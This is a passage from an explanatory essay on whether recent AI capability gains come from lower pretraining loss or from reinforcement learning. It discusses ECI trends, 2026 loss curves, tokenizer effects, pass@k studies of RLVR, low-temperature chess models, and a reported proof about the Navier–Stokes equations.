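where a, b and c are constants. The formula accounts for 90% of the variation in scores. The constant c is the yearly gain for models whose base models predict equally well, and it came to 6.9 points, with a 95% interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The best open models as a group gained 13.3 points a year. Ability at a fixed loss therefore rose 52% as fast as the open frontier (with an interval from 35% to 75%).

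The estimate doesn't quite show that half the progress came from prediction and half from later training. The release date reflects everything that improved without lowering the loss, including longer reasoning at the time of use. Developers with the best base models probably also spend the most on reinforcement learning, in which case the formula counts some of the gain from reinforcement learning as a gain from lower loss. The sample also contains only reasoning models, so it leaves out jumps like the one from GPT-4o to o1. The share for later training would probably have been higher if the study had covered the years when developers introduced reasoning. Ivanov is unsure whether his result applies to the leading closed models.

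Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) covers that earlier change and reports faster progress on three of four measures: the ECI, a set of mathematics tests, and METR's estimate of how long a task models can complete. On these three, reasoning models began with a sudden jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth, WeirdML V2, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code without outside tools, showed no acceleration.

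The three measures on which progress sped up focus on programming and mathematics, where software can check answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. Epoch AI warns that progress elsewhere may not have accelerated as much. If so, reinforcement learning has mostly improved models in subjects with checkable answers, and more of their breadth comes from pretraining. The contrast with WeirdML V2 only weakly supports this, because that benchmark also tests programming and has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models.

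The timing of each company's progress is another clue. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress on the ECI roughly doubled in speed in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Many people attribute Anthropic's speedup to coding agents that help with AI research. nostalgebraist asks whether reinforcement learning for reasoning caused both speedups and reached full scale later at Anthropic. But Anthropic's pretraining loss also fell faster from around late 2025, so its models were improving through both prediction and later training.

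### The fall in loss during 2026

The pretraining loss of OpenAI's models began to fall much faster in 2026. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, fitted two straight lines to the 13 released models. The loss falls by 0.022 a year on the first line, which runs until February 2026, and by 0.156 a year on the second, 7.1 times as fast. The second line is based on only five points, and according to 机器之心, METR considers anything from about four to ten times as fast to be plausible.

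机器之心 reports that METR found no similar acceleration in the ECI, so a given drop in loss does not bring a fixed gain in ability. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning had already kept ability rising while the loss was nearly flat. When the loss began to fall faster, pretraining may have produced some of the gains that had been coming from reinforcement learning, without making total progress seven times as fast.

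The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of how the company measured it. As Ivanov describes the objection, OpenAI measured loss on code, and recent models have trained with more emphasis on code. A model could then get much better at predicting code without getting much better at predicting anything else. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the curve, but notes that OpenAI admits its test data are limited.

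Ivanov's data make this objection less worrying, at least for open models. He measured the models' loss on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection, all written after their training data ended. The losses on the three collections correlated strongly, and his main result hardly changed with the choice of collection. Anthropic's curve also bends downward in 2026, from 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 0.250 in April 2026 and 0.237 for Fable 5.2. A quirk of OpenAI's test data couldn't explain that, although both companies may have shifted their training towards code.

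Changing the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, can also distort comparisons. In the chocolate example, the cautious model gave "chocolate" a probability of 0.04, which adds 3.219 to the total loss. If a new tokenizer splits the word into "choc" and "olate", and the model gives the first piece 0.04 and the second 1, the word still adds 3.219. But the sentence now has five tokens instead of four, so the average loss falls from 2.303 to 1.842, even though the model is no better at predicting the sentence. OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the curve may not correct for this. An uncorrected change could distort the small step between those two models, but not the large fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

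A model's loss can also get worse without the model becoming less capable. Kaplan mentions changes near the end of pretraining, and extra training objectives, that would raise a base model's loss without making the finished product weaker. Ivanov gives a more extreme example, a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its loss on ordinary text would be infinite, because it gives some real tokens a probability of zero, but it could still be extremely capable. Low loss is a sign that a model has learned a great deal, but loss doesn't measure everything a model can do.

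The newest Anthropic models illustrate both points. An unreleased model from August had a loss of 0.238 and scored 175.8. Fable 5.2 had almost the same loss but scored 3.6 points more. An unreleased model from November had both a lower loss, 0.225, and the highest score of all, 186.3, which is the pattern Pachocki would expect.

### Creating abilities or bringing them out

Even a large gain from reinforcement learning might come from abilities the model learned in pretraining. Raschka holds that later training gives a model access to knowledge it already has. If that is all it does, o3's extra 22 points came from abilities that its base model already had but that were not apparent from the loss.

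Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They gave many attempts at each problem to base models and to versions of those models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). They counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right, a measure called pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. The RLVR-trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them when both had dozens or hundreds, in mathematics, programming and questions about pictures.

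A made-up example with two problems shows how this can happen. The base model has a 2% chance of solving each problem on any given attempt. After RLVR, it solves the first 60% of the time and never solves the second.

| | Base model | After RLVR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average score with 1 attempt | 2% | 30% |
| Average score with 256 attempts | 99.4% | 50% |

RLVR has made the model far more useful but has narrowed the range of problems it can solve at all. Yue and colleagues concluded that the RLVR methods they tested mostly made models more likely to find solutions that the base models could already produce. By contrast, they found that distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a stronger model's reasoning, did add to the problems a model could solve.

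Guessing is a problem for this measure. In the American mathematics competition AIME, a common test for models, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore counted an attempt only if its reasoning was correct too. On this stricter measure, the RLVR-trained model they studied stayed ahead of its base model even with many attempts. But Yue and colleagues had checked some of the base models' solutions by hand and found sound reasoning for most of the hard problems they examined. Guessing is also unlikely to produce a program that passes its tests. So lucky answers explain part of Yue and colleagues' result but probably not all of it.

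The amount of reinforcement learning also matters. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. The trained model solved some puzzles that the starting model failed no matter how many attempts it was given. The gains tended to be largest where the starting model had been weakest. The starting model wasn't a pure base model, because it had already learned to imitate a stronger model's reasoning, but reinforcement learning still added abilities that repeated attempts couldn't bring out.

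The cleanest evidence that later training can add new skills comes from an artificial task. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, first taught a model a set of invented operations on strings of letters. They then used reinforcement learning on problems that combined two operations, such as applying one to the result of another. The model learned to combine operations in ways it hadn't practised and to handle longer chains than any it had trained on. Training it to predict the next token of correct solutions didn't have this effect. The skill of combining operations was new, but the model had to know the individual operations first.

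This suggests how both sides can be right. A language model gives every possible text at least a tiny probability, so in a trivial sense any answer is already in the base model. The important difference is how many attempts it would take to find that answer. Suppose a solution has 100 steps and the base model gets each one right 80% of the time. It will complete the whole solution about once in five billion attempts. If reinforcement learning raises the rate for each step to 99%, the model will complete the solution in 37% of its attempts. For practical purposes, it has then gained the ability to solve the problem, even though it could already do each step fairly well.

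Training can reach that point even though there are almost no successes on the 100-step problem to reward. With the same 80% chance of getting each step right, the model solves a ten-step problem 11% of the time, so it can learn from short problems first and then move on to longer ones. So it makes sense that Yue and colleagues saw little that was new in problems the base models could already sometimes solve, while Yuan and colleagues saw a new skill when they trained on combinations. Most of these experiments used small models and much less reinforcement learning than the leading developers use, so they can show what reinforcement learning can add but not how much it added to o3.

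### Whether human writing sets a ceiling

A base model's predictions can contain better answers than most of its sources give, even though it is trained to predict what people would write, including their mistakes. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) showed this with chess in *Transcendence*. They trained small transformers, without reinforcement learning, to predict moves in online games by players below a certain rating. Models trained only on games by players rated up to 1,000, or up to 1,300, played at about 1,500.

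The improvement came from how the software chose moves. Normally it draws each move according to the model's probabilities. At a lower setting of the temperature, T, it first raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. In a position where 40% of players find the best move and 25%, 20% and 15% choose three worse ones, a perfect predictor gives the moves those probabilities. It plays the best move 40% of the time at a temperature of 1, as the players do, and about 99% of the time at a temperature of 0.1.

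Low temperature works like a majority vote. Players make different mistakes, so the most popular move is often better than a typical player's choice. The method fails when most players make the same mistake, because lowering the temperature then makes that mistake more common. The players must also disagree enough for the vote to help, and the model trained on players rated up to 1,500 gained little.

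A predictor can therefore perform better than its average source, even without later training. But 1,500 is an ordinary chess rating, and the model never approached the strength of a chess engine. A vote also can't produce an answer that no voter has thought of. To produce a new theorem, a system has to combine known ideas in a way that nobody has written down.

Systems built on language models can now solve problems that people have not solved. 日本時事新聞 reports that on 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced the solution of a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, in the version where a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The solution came from an unreleased model, much stronger than GPT-6 Astra, running as about 10,000 agents. Mathematicians had worked on the problem for decades without solving it, so the model had no human solution to imitate. Systems trained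 on human text can therefore do more than rearrange what people already know, unless rearranging is defined broadly enough to include proving new theorems.

The proof is much weaker evidence about prediction on its own. Developers of leading models reward them for correct mathematics, which makes them more like McGoldrick's second chess program. Running thousands of agents also helps, independently of training. A system with a one in 10,000 chance of finding a proof on each attempt has about a 63% chance of finding it in 10,000 independent attempts, provided that a correct proof can be recognised. A base model that would almost never produce the proof in a single attempt might succeed with enough attempts and a reliable checker, but it would need much more computation.

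The timing suggests that pretraining mattered a good deal. OpenAI already had reasoning models in 2024, but by Pachocki's account the run of major mathematical results began only with a model at a loss of about 0.76. However, the amount of reinforcement learning and the number of agents had also grown by then. Larsen, Lifland and Westover think that today's pretrained models may already be good enough for later training alone to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026). A direct test would be to give GPT-4o's base model the reinforcement learning and the thousands of agents of 2026, and see how many of the same theorems it could prove.
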